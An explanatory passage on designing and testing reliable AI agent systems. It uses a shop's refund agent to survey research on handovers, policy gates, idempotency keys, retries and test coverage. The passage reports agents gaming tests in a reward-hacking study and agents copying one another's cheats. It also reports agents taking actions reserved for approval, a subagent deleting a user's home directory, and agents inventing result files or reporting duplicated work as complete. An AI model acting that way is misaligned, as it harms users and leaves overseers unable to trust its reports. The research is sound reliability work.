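Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures in all three arrangements tested. Choosing a model from a different vendor brought no consistent further improvement. In the main experiment, which used models from different vendors, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one failed, presumably because some tasks were hard for any model.

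These were fairly small models with high failure rates, so the exact figures won't apply to the shop. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5 as the first agent failed on only 1.7% of tasks, but the reported rates imply that the second agent also failed on nearly all of those tasks. The shop can measure the overlap between its own checkers by giving both the same known bad refunds and counting how many both miss.

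### Information and authority lost in handovers

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, so they have internal connections as well as external ones. Zhou and colleagues tested three such arrangements on 100 tasks, including web shopping, office work and software repair. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructed a worker, the worker passed evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed its judgement to a decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegated to a worker and judged the result. The "flat" arrangement kept the sequential chain but also sent the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker.

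The researchers ran the tasks more than 29,000 times across three models and deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The success rate in runs with faults was 53.0% for the flat arrangement, 3.3% for the sequential and 3.2% for the hierarchical. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19.3–27.0% of failed runs into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%.

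Those averages make the flat arrangement look better than it is, because five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, which its extra path bypassed. When Zhou and colleagues dropped a message before the paths divided, the flat arrangement's advantage was less than one percentage point, since a second path helps only if it avoids the fault. In a follow-up test of recovery methods, none of 18 runs succeeded when every evidence path was corrupted, even with all the protections on.

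Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. Among failures with full detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share was 76.2% for incomplete messages and zero when the evidence message was lost or too late. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it because it was still readable. The shop's reviewers face the same problem when the agent's summary of a case is incomplete. The researchers caused every fault themselves, so they could measure how much harm such faults do but not how often they occur.

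A handover can lose limits on authority too. Suppose a member of staff asks a supervising agent to work out what the shop owes for a $180 blender, but not to pay until she has seen the photos. The supervisor tells a payment agent to refund $180 but leaves out her condition. The $200 limit in the code doesn't stop the payment.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 office tasks to test whether agents would take actions the user had reserved for later approval. For instance, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had the tool to fax it, but faxing needed approval. Nobody attacked the system or tried to mislead it. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equal agents in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to others, the rate was 11.7%. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8%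 with three.

When the user's instruction was lost, more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handover, whatever the depth of the hierarchy. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra levels mainly create more opportunities to act after the limit has disappeared. They also caution that the deeper hierarchies had more handovers and more exposure to tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

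Testing each model separately would not have predicted these results. Hierarchies using only GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, and those using only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often left out the user's limit when it restated the task. When this happened, Sol workers rarely took the reserved action, but Nano workers often did.

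Xu and colleagues also describe a real incident from July 2026, in which a user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. In the experiments, checking every tool call against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations, but lowered the task completion rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

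### Feedback loops and copied behaviour

A feedback loop forms when a system's output later becomes its input, as happens with the refund agent's memory. If the agent wrongly notes that it checked a customer's identity, it may rely on that note the next time the customer writes. When several agents share a record, one agent's mistake can reach all of them, so shared records belong on the dependency map too.

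*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, spreads through such records. Vaid tested 20,111 agents built on six commercial models across 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

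When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated even without an example to copy. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty team record and instructions without that sentence.

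Catching a cheat gave limited protection against later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% for a cheat the system had accepted.

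Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid did not assign neighbours' behaviour at random, so some of this gap may be because cheating was easier on some problems. The earlier experiments, which changed only what the record contained, are better evidence that exposure causes copying.

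The habit of cheating did not always last. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty.

The percentages from Vaid's experiments don't predict how often refund agents would cheat. Vaid used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for 14 of the 17 experiments, and the models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also gave honest agents no way to pass every test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

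The shop could still create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its software closes a case only when the agent has ticked "identity verified", even if the customer has no way to prove their identity. One agent might tick the box without checking, and other agents would then see the closed case in the shared history. Tests with one agent and an empty history would miss this, so the shop should also test agents that can read one another's graded work.

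### When adding an agent helps

Pan and colleagues argue that a stage with no new information relevant to the decision only reprocesses the same evidence and may lose some of it. If the shop adds a second agent that reads the same email and summary as the first, its agreement is weak support for a refund. A second agent that looks up the carrier's delivery record has evidence the first one didn't, so it could expose a false claim even if both agents use the same model.

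Voting among several agents also has limits. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. But *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that the step that combines the votes is a single point of failure. If that step fails 1% of the time, the total error rate rises to about 3.8%, and adding agents can't bring it below 1%. Errors with a shared cause set another minimum. If half of each agent's errors come from a misleading policy page that all three read, at least 5% of decisions will be wrong. Sending disagreements to a person won't catch those errors, because the agents agree.

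How the agents are connected affects which weakness remains. Pan and colleagues note that a chain can lose evidence through repeated summaries, a central coordinator can become a single point of failure, and a dense network can reinforce a false consensus. Maier described a similar problem in older networks. The Internet and the more centralised telephone system both proved vulnerable to network-wide failures, although the Internet's decentralised control should have made it less prone to them.

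Dividing work among agents can still be worthwhile. In Xu and colleagues' tests, hierarchies took more unauthorised actions than single agents but completed 97.1% of tasks, against about 86%. Most of the gain came from the first level of supervisors. Going from one level to three raised completion by only 4.6 percentage points and increased unauthorised actions about sevenfold. The refund agent's task is short and one agent can hold all the evidence, so the shop has little to gain from a hierarchy. It would do better to add one check that reads the payment log directly.

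## Designing the system to contain a wrong output or a failed tool

A check on the payment log catches a bad refund only after the money has moved. The shop can also put controls between the model's output and the payment. Each control has a drawback, usually delay or refused requests, and each can fail.

### From the model's output to an approved action

The model's request to refund the kettle reaches the harness as text. With structured output, the model fills in named fields, such as an order number, an item and a reason. Schema validation then checks each field's type and permitted values before anything else runs. This stops malformed requests but not well-formed mistakes, because 46 is as valid an amount as 64. The shop can avoid that error by leaving out the amount field and taking the price from the order.

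A rejected form requires another model call, and a specific error message makes the second attempt more likely to succeed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. A form can also be too strict. If the only reasons it offers are "damaged" and "late", the model will record a kettle that gave someone a shock as "damaged", so the form needs an "other" option that sends the case to a person.

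Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. At the shop, the harness could replace the agent's unlimited access to orders and email with a lookup tool that returns only the orders of the customer who wrote in and an email tool that replies only to the address on the order. Staff would then have to handle some legitimate requests, such as one from somebody who received the kettle as a gift. Least privilege also doesn't prevent actions that are permitted but wrong, such as a $150 refund to a customer who sent back an empty box.

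A policy gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Pan and colleagues stress that the agent must not be able to disable or alter the gate. For the kettle refund, the gate checks that the order exists, that it is within the returns period, that the amount exceeds neither the price nor $200, and that nobody has already refunded the item. The last check needs the payment provider's live records, because the shop's database copies them only once a night.

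Rules that apply to one action at a time would still allow five $200 refunds to the same customer. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and here a running total per customer would be enough. Someone also has to update the gate whenever the returns policy changes, or it will block valid refunds. The gate can check only facts it can look up, so it can't check whether the kettle is really cracked.

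The shop must also decide what happens when the gate can't reach a decision, perhaps because the provider's records are unavailable. A gate that fails open lets the action through, while one that fails closed blocks it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Song Xu, 2026) compared the two in a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Given 100 actions with invalid or outdated authority, the fail-open version carried out all of them and the fail-closed versions carried out none. Those counts follow from the design, so the more useful finding is that the simplest fail-closed version was no slower than the fail-open one.

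The main drawback of failing closed is that customers wait while the check is down. That is acceptable for a payment, which is hard to recover. If the shop also had a program that checked the tone of outgoing emails, that check could fail open, since an odd greeting does less harm than a day without replies.

Some refunds need human judgement as well as rules. A person who looks at the photos of a $350 coffee machine may notice that they show a different model. But confirming 10,000 refunds a month at three minutes each would take staff 500 hours, so the shop reserves confirmation for costly cases. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely. Each approval should cover one exact action. If the agent changes the amount afterwards, the gate should block the payment and require a new approval.

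### Timeouts and retries

Once the gate approves the refund, the harness calls the payment provider. A timeout limits how long the harness waits, so that one stuck call doesn't hold up other cases. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the limit from the service's past response times. If 99.9% of refund calls finish within eight seconds, the limit is eight seconds. With 10,000 refunds a month, about 10 calls would still time out with nothing wrong, and the provider may have paid any of those refunds. A much shorter limit would be risky, because a slight slowdown at the provider could make every request time out and trigger a retry.

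Retrying a request gets it past a brief fault. To avoid retry storms, Amazon's engineers limit the number of attempts, lengthen the wait after each one (backoff) and randomize the wait so that clients don't all retry at once (jitter). For most operations that take little computation, they also retry in only one layer of the software. This prevents retries in several layers from multiplying, as they did when one model call became 27.

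Retries in a low-level library are especially risky because they are hidden from the model and the rest of the harness. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, Li (2026) ran agents on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing, and injected faults into their calls. When Li added automatic retries beneath the model, the share of runs with faults in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A team can end up with such retries by accident because many client libraries, including most from AWS, retry by default. The shop should turn them off for payments and control payment retries in the harness.

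### How an error reaches the model

If the harness doesn't handle an error, the model has to decide whether to retry the call, change it or stop. Woo and colleagues tested how the way an error is delivered affects that decision, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When the error arrived as the tool's result, as it normally does, five of the six models in the main part of the first study retried after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, although retrying was correct. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always acted correctly.

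Removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary delivery, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. It stopped every time when the researchers kept the failed call and added the same note after it in a new user message.

Woo and colleagues built this last form into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It produced no measurable gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet. In a small test where a data service refused access, a coding agent with the notes reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the notes, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5.

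The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A client program given the exact kind of each fault did 16.8 and 18.5 points better, even though it left its guidance in the tool's result. The shop's harness makes the tool call and often has the information to identify what went wrong, so it should label the error itself.

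Payments need a differently worded label. Woo and colleagues' label for temporary failures tells the model that a retry should succeed, which is reasonable for the read-only tools in their controlled tests. After a payment times out, the harness should instead tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must not repeat the call.

The harness also shouldn't overstate its safeguards to the model. In one of Li's tests, the model was told that a safeguard would check for an earlier write before allowing an identical retry. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol passed 3% of cases to a person instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect requests still in progress.

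### Circuit breakers and fallbacks

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that opens and cuts off calls to a service after a set number of failures within a set period. It later allows trial calls and closes again after enough of them succeed in a row. The threshold has to suit the traffic. At the shop's 28 requests an hour, a breaker that needs five failures in a minute would almost never open. A breaker that counts only failed calls will also stay closed while the model returns fluent wrong answers.

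The Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers put a system into a separate mode that is hard to test, and that they can lengthen recovery. It describes an alternative in which a client may retry freely until it uses up an allowance, then only at a fixed rate.

At 99.5% availability, about 100 requests a month arrive while the model is unavailable. A second model could handle them, but the shop would have to test it against the whole release standard, and it might be down too if both models' providers use the same cloud region.

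A simple rule, such as refunding any item under $30 delivered in the past month, is cheaper and much easier to test. But it doesn't read the email, so it would refund a dangerous kettle without anyone seeing the warning, and customers could exploit it once they noticed the pattern. Staff would make better decisions, but at 15 minutes a case they would need 25 hours a month, and one long outage could create most of that work in a single afternoon.

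Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article in the Amazon Builders' Library. The article compares fallbacks to the whiteboards that airport staff fill in when the display boards fail. Passengers need the whiteboards, but the boards are hard to read and update, and staff make mistakes writing on them. Most refunds can wait, so the shop's best fallback is a queue that holds requests until the model is working again. A keyword search can find emails that mention a shock or a fire and send those to staff at once.

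### A crash after payment

Suppose the harness requests the $64 refund and the provider pays it, but the harness's server crashes before recording the confirmation. When the server restarts, the case is still open, and the harness has no record of whether the provider paid the refund, is still processing it, or never received the request.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a harness has to guess whether a $64 refund went through. If the harness sends the refund again, the customer may receive $128. If it assumes the first attempt worked, the customer may receive nothing. If it reverses the refund to be safe, it may take back $64 that it never paid.

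Checking the provider's records before retrying often prevents duplicate writes, but it can fail when the original request is still in progress. In Li's tests, when a write had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before acting. When the original request was still in progress, they typically checked, found nothing and sent it again, and the duplicate rate was 56%.

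Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicate payments unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Until a delayed payment appears, the harness can't distinguish it from a lost request. A harness that always resends lost requests will therefore also resend some delayed ones and pay twice.

Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and predictable. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the figure to only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

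A better solution combines four measures, starting with a stable request identity, or idempotency key. This is the reference number that the shop already repeats on every retry. If the shop builds it from the order number and the individual unit, a second email about the same kettle produces the same key, while a second cracked kettle gets its own. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes a block of time in its keys. A harness that had to recompute such a key after a crash could get a different one and pay again.

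Code should generate the key, because a model may change it. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent made up a new key for two other retries, and both caused duplicates.

The harness also keeps a durable record called an action ledger, which it writes to before sending each request and updates afterwards. After the crash, the harness finds the kettle refund marked "in progress" in the ledger, along with the refund's key.

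The key works only if the payment provider is an idempotent target, which carries out the request for each key at most once. *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result for any repeat. If the repeat has different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Chargebee, a billing service, keeps keys for 30 minutes. An employee who retries Friday's refund on Monday could therefore pay it twice despite the key. Stripe also returns the saved result when that result was a server error, so repeating the request may never show whether the customer got the money.

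Reconciliation settles such cases by comparing the ledger with the provider's own records:

| Ledger after the restart | Provider's records | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Not needed | Starts the refund |
| In progress | Refund paid | Marks it complete and emails the customer |
| In progress | No refund found | Sends it again with the same key, if the key is still valid |
| In progress | No answer | Leaves it open and alerts a person |
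| Complete | Not needed | Doesn't pay again |

If the provider has no record because the original request is still in progress, the shared key prevents a second payment.

### Testing the four measures together

Xu tested a runtime with all four measures by replaying 96 recorded model responses from 24 constructed cases. The ten fault classes included crashes at different points, lost or delayed replies, repeated requests, failed writes and tampering with records. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, including 4,000 without a fault on each. Xu then compared the runtime's records with the target system's own count of completed actions.

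In 200 trials involving a crash after the action or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each repeated an action in 117 trials. The simpler versions had no protection against repeats, so a large gap is unsurprising.

Xu also tested the full version with parts removed. Without reconciliation, the runtime still repeated no actions, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials with a crash after the action. Without the ledger and its related functions, it also repeated no actions, but all 170 actions checked for missing records had taken effect without a final entry, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. A shop that uses only idempotency keys could therefore avoid duplicate payments but still not know whether a payment went through.

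Some of that uncertainty comes from Xu's design, because the runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. If the provider returns the original result for a repeated key, resending the action with the same key while it is still valid would settle many of these cases.

In a further set of trials, with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the target accepted the change only from a particular earlier state, so it rejected the second attempt. This suggests an easier form of protection. A payment provider could protect the shop by accepting a refund only while an item is marked as not refunded.

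The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the fail-open version (3 against 21 on Windows, and 42 against 319 on Linux). At three actions a second, the shop could still process 20,000 refunds in under two hours, so the slowdown would matter little to it, but it could rule out the design for a much busier service.

Xu ran each trial on a single host, with a controlled target that honoured the keys. The results therefore don't show how the runtime would perform across several servers or with a real payment provider. The trials also reused the same 24 cases, so they provide much less evidence than 7,513 independent tests would. The close agreement between the Windows and Linux results shows only that one program behaved consistently on both systems.

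Li's experiments are also simulations, but they cover nine models and 25,930 runs. When Li made the services accept a key with every write and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

### Undoing and recording actions

Some bad refunds will pass every check, so it helps if the shop can reverse them. The shop could hold approved refunds until the evening and cancel any mistakes before the payout, although every customer would wait longer. Trofimov and Novikov point out that undoing an action doesn't undo what other people did in response. A customer who has read "your refund is on its way" may have bought another kettle, so the shop should send the confirmation email only after the hold ends.

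A tool's description often doesn't state whether its actions are reversible or safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has optional labels for tools that are destructive or safe to repeat. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 MCP tools and found that 26% had no labels. The labels are also unenforced hints, and none of them describes how to undo an action. The team therefore has to read each provider's documentation and test that the tools behave as documented.

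The team needs a log to tell which control didn't stop a failure. Pan and colleagues recommend a record that links each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, its tool calls, permission checks, human decisions, external effects and any recovery. The harness and the provider should supply these facts because the agent's own reports are unreliable. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

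The log takes up little storage. Xu's full version added about 10 kilobytes per action on Windows, which would come to roughly 200 megabytes for 20,000 refunds. Privacy is a bigger concern because the log will contain customers' messages and addresses. The shop has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

The log can fail as well. Xu's runtime would not mark an action complete without saved evidence, and when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. If the shop's harness can't write the ledger entry before a refund, it shouldn't issue the refund. If it can't save the confirmation afterwards, it should leave the refund open and check with the provider later, because the customer may already have the money.

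## Testing the code and data around the model

The ledger, the policy gate and the retry rules are ordinary code, so the shop can test them without calling the model. These tests take little compute and are repeatable, and a failure usually points to a particular piece of code. Checking whether the model makes good decisions still requires running the whole agent repeatedly.

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. For example, it might pass the same kettle twice to the function that builds idempotency keys and check that the keys match. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the parser, the gate and the ledger. It can fail even if every unit test passes, for example because the gate works in dollars and the ledger in cents.

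A contract test checks that two components agree about the messages they exchange. The shop can send refunds to the payment provider's test environment and check that the provider reads "64" as dollars, returns the original result when the same refund is sent again with the same key, and rejects a repeated key with a different amount. The shop has to repeat these tests even when its own code stays the same, because the provider may have changed something.

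A regression test reruns a case that used to work, or one that failed and was then fixed, to check that a later change hasn't broken it. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the changed part first and then its connections to the rest of the agent. When someone adds a company policy to the knowledge base, for instance, developers query the knowledge base directly and then test whether the agent retrieves the policy. If only the second test fails, the fault is probably in the connection between the agent and the knowledge base. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, report faster diagnosis, but their evidence is qualitative.

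### Replacing the model with scripted replies

A harness test needs model output, but a real model may write something different each time. Developers therefore use a mock, a stand-in that returns replies they have written or recorded. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the mock object, which replaces the real component, from the stub, which sets the mock object's replies, and the mock assertion, which checks how other code used the mock object.

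One example is a payment function that may try up to three times but should retry only after a timeout. The stub makes the first call time out and the second succeed. A faulty function that then makes a third call still reports success, so a test that checks only the result misses the fault. A mock assertion that requires exactly two calls catches it.

The shop can test the refund agent's harness the same way, replacing the model with a scripted reply and the payment provider with a mock that counts calls. Three such tests cover a malformed amount, an unknown tool name and a partial reply.

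For a full refund, the harness takes the price from the order, but a partial refund needs an amount from the model. Suppose the shop overcharged the buyer of a $180 blender by $1.50 for delivery, and the scripted reply gives the refund amount as "1,50". Code that deletes commas would read this as $150, which is below both the price and the $200 limit, so the gate would let it through. The test passes if the harness makes no payment, tells the model which format to use, and sends the case to staff after a second bad amount.

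The limit on attempts matters because rejecting a bad value can cause a different failure. Chen and colleagues traced 62 of their 255 model-dependent bugs to unexpected values in tool requests. Of these, 19 crashed the agent and another 19 sent it into a loop of failed retries. LangChain's harness usually crashed, while Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which retried and failed again.

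In the unknown-tool test, the scripted reply calls "refund_order", but the real tool is named "issue_refund". The harness should run nothing and return the list of valid names. The test also checks that the harness doesn't substitute the closest match, because guessing may be harmless for a lookup but could move money here.

To test the partial reply, the mock sends the start of a request to refund $15.00 and closes the connection after the "1". Some parsers repair incomplete text by adding the missing brackets, which would turn this into a valid request for $1. The harness should discard the fragment, make no payment and call the model again with the customer's email still in the context. Chen and colleagues describe a similar fault with empty replies, in which Gemini-CLI silently dropped the user's latest prompt and continued.

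### Recorded runs and what mocks miss

Developers can also build tests from real incidents. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can later replay the run, choosing which steps return their recorded results and which run again with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent issued a refund after taking the amount from the order number. The regression test replays the model's bad request, runs the repaired refund tool on it, and checks that a cap blocks the payment.

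What a test replays determines what it can find. When Chawla and Koul replayed every step from the recording, the test result was the same with and without the cap, because the refund tool never ran. They then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. Full replay detected none of them, while tests that ran the tool detected 51. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the remaining 141, mostly because each recording contains only one input. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check. None of the undetected faults allowed the recorded unsafe action. Chawla and Koul built all six incidents themselves and simulated the model, so the results show that the method works but not how many faults it would find elsewhere.

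Chronicle stores a streamed reply only in its assembled form, so the shop would have to write the partial-reply test by hand. Recordings also go out of date. If the payment provider renames a field, a replayed test will still pass against the old reply, and only a contract test will reveal the change.

A related weakness of handwritten mocks is that they contain their author's assumptions. A developer who wrongly thinks the provider expects dollars will probably make the same mistake in both the code and the mock, so the tests won't catch it. Coding agents may make this problem more common. Ning and colleagues cite a study of 1.2 million code changes in which coding agents added mocks more often than human developers.

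Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from 165 test suites and had language models and coding agents write replacements. On the Python suites, the agents' versions passed 86% of test cases on average but reproduced only 46% of the original stubs. Some differences may be harmless, since two stubs can test the same behaviour with different values. Even so, a passing test is weak evidence that its mocks resemble the real service. Kohl and colleagues add that an integration test does little to test integration if every component is a mock.

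### Measuring how much the tests check

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found conventional tests in 87.3% of 157 open-source agent projects, but systematic testing of behaviour over several tool calls was far less common. Developers use coverage to measure how thorough tests are. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that they exercise.

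Suppose a developer writes the refund agent's $200 limit like this:

```
route = "staff"
if amount < 200:
    route = "pay"
```

A test with a $64 refund runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50%, because the condition was never false. Adding a $350 refund raises branch coverage to 100%, and both tests pass. But the code still sends a refund of exactly $200 to staff, because the developer typed "<" instead of "<=".

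Mutation testing measures whether tests would notice such mistakes. A program makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. Each changed version is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them now fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number generated. With the code corrected to `amount <= 200`, three mutants give these results:

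| Mutant | Tests at $64 and $350 | With $200 added | With $201 also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount > 200` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `amount < 200` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `amount <= 201` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Mutation score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

Coverage is 100% in every column. A team that relies on a coverage target, such as the 80% that *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) sets for its higher level, could meet it without testing a boundary. Mutation testing takes much longer than measuring coverage, because the tests run again for every mutant. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original.

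### Ten open-source agents

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to ten widely used agents. They separated the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that parses replies and dispatches tool calls, from the rest. On average, this code made up 22% of lines but 32% of branches, so it contains more decisions per line than the rest.

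The agents' own tests ran an average of 44.27% of the lines in this code and 41.18% of the branches. The mutation score, which is the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detected, was 33.60%. About 38% of all the inserted faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that a test ran without detecting the change.

Projects varied widely around these averages. Tests for RD-Agent, a research agent, covered 5% of the lines that depend on model output, while tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, covered 93%. Even Kimi Code's tests missed 29% of the mutants. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's results to shared testing tools, including helpers that build valid model replies and local servers that imitate outside services. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with 57% line coverage, also has many mocks, but its developers must rebuild a valid setup for each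 new situation. This compares only two projects, so other differences between them may also contribute to the gap in results.

In a sample of 700 decision points, the tests exercised every outcome for half of the policy checks and 38% of the points that handle tool actions, but only 18% of those that handle error recovery. A policy check has a few clear outcomes, whereas a recovery test has to recreate everything that led up to the error. The refund agent's gate should therefore be fairly easy to test, but its behaviour after a crash will need more work.

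Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write the missing tests. It looks for untested code that depends on model output, then has the model write a test, run it and revise it. Its main addition is to give the model information about contracts, which are the data, earlier state and order of calls that each part of the harness requires. For example, a tool's result has to match the call that produced it. The model receives general instructions to respect contracts and can look up the definition of any object it needs. Without this help, it may write a test that fails because the setup could never occur in the real system.

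The researchers tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that no existing test could expose. They gave each generator the bug's location but no description of it. A detection counted only if the new test failed on the old code, passed on the repaired code and was confirmed by a manual check. HarnessTester detected 43 bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose generators and 15 for HarnessTester without its contract support. The contract support therefore explains much of the gain. But HarnessTester missed 207 bugs, or 83%, even with their locations. All the generators used GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might do better.

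HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of those. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports. One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser and removes secrets before saving its history. The code that removes secrets checked text and simple lists but skipped lists inside other lists, so a password stored there stayed in the file. Similar code at the shop could leave customers' addresses in the refund agent's log.

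### Checking the data

The harness can pass every test and still refuse valid refunds because it retrieved last year's returns policy, so the data needs its own tests. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents a checklist developed at Google, with seven tests each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section scores, so a high score for monitoring can't make up for a low one for data.

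Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that none of the tests was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered an untested thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs. Several others relied on checks in the larger service that supplied their data, although their requirements could differ from that service's. The shop could make the same mistake with its order database. An order with no delivery date may look fine to the IT team, but the agent can't apply a returns period without one.

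The 2017 checklist assumes that a team trains its own model. Current guidance for such teams goes further in making later steps depend on the data checks. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, requires the data stage to produce a validated dataset version, a quality report, and a record of the data's structure and origin, which later stages use to decide whether to proceed. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) described tests that deliberately stop the pipeline when data quality is too low. The shop trains nothing, so it has to apply the same discipline to its orders, policy documents and test cases:

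| Check | Test for the refund agent | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Schema (required fields and types) | Every order has an item, price, currency and delivery date | A missing date makes the returns period impossible to apply |
| Ranges | No price is negative or above the dearest item on sale | A $64 kettle appears as $6,400 |
| Freshness | The latest order is recent; the policy hasn't expired | The database has stopped updating |
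| Duplicates | One record per item sold; one policy for each date | Search returns two conflicting policies |
| Leakage | No test request is in the prompt, memory or document store | Test results look better than they should |
| Document version | The log names the policy version used | The agent applies the wrong year's rules |

Teams often use range checks to catch changes in units. Google Cloud gives the example of a supplier's system that switches from dollars to yen. Its guidelines also recommend checking that values occur in the expected proportions, for instance that half of payments are in cash. Such a check will also fail if more customers start paying by card, so someone has to decide whether the data is wrong or customers' behavior has changed.

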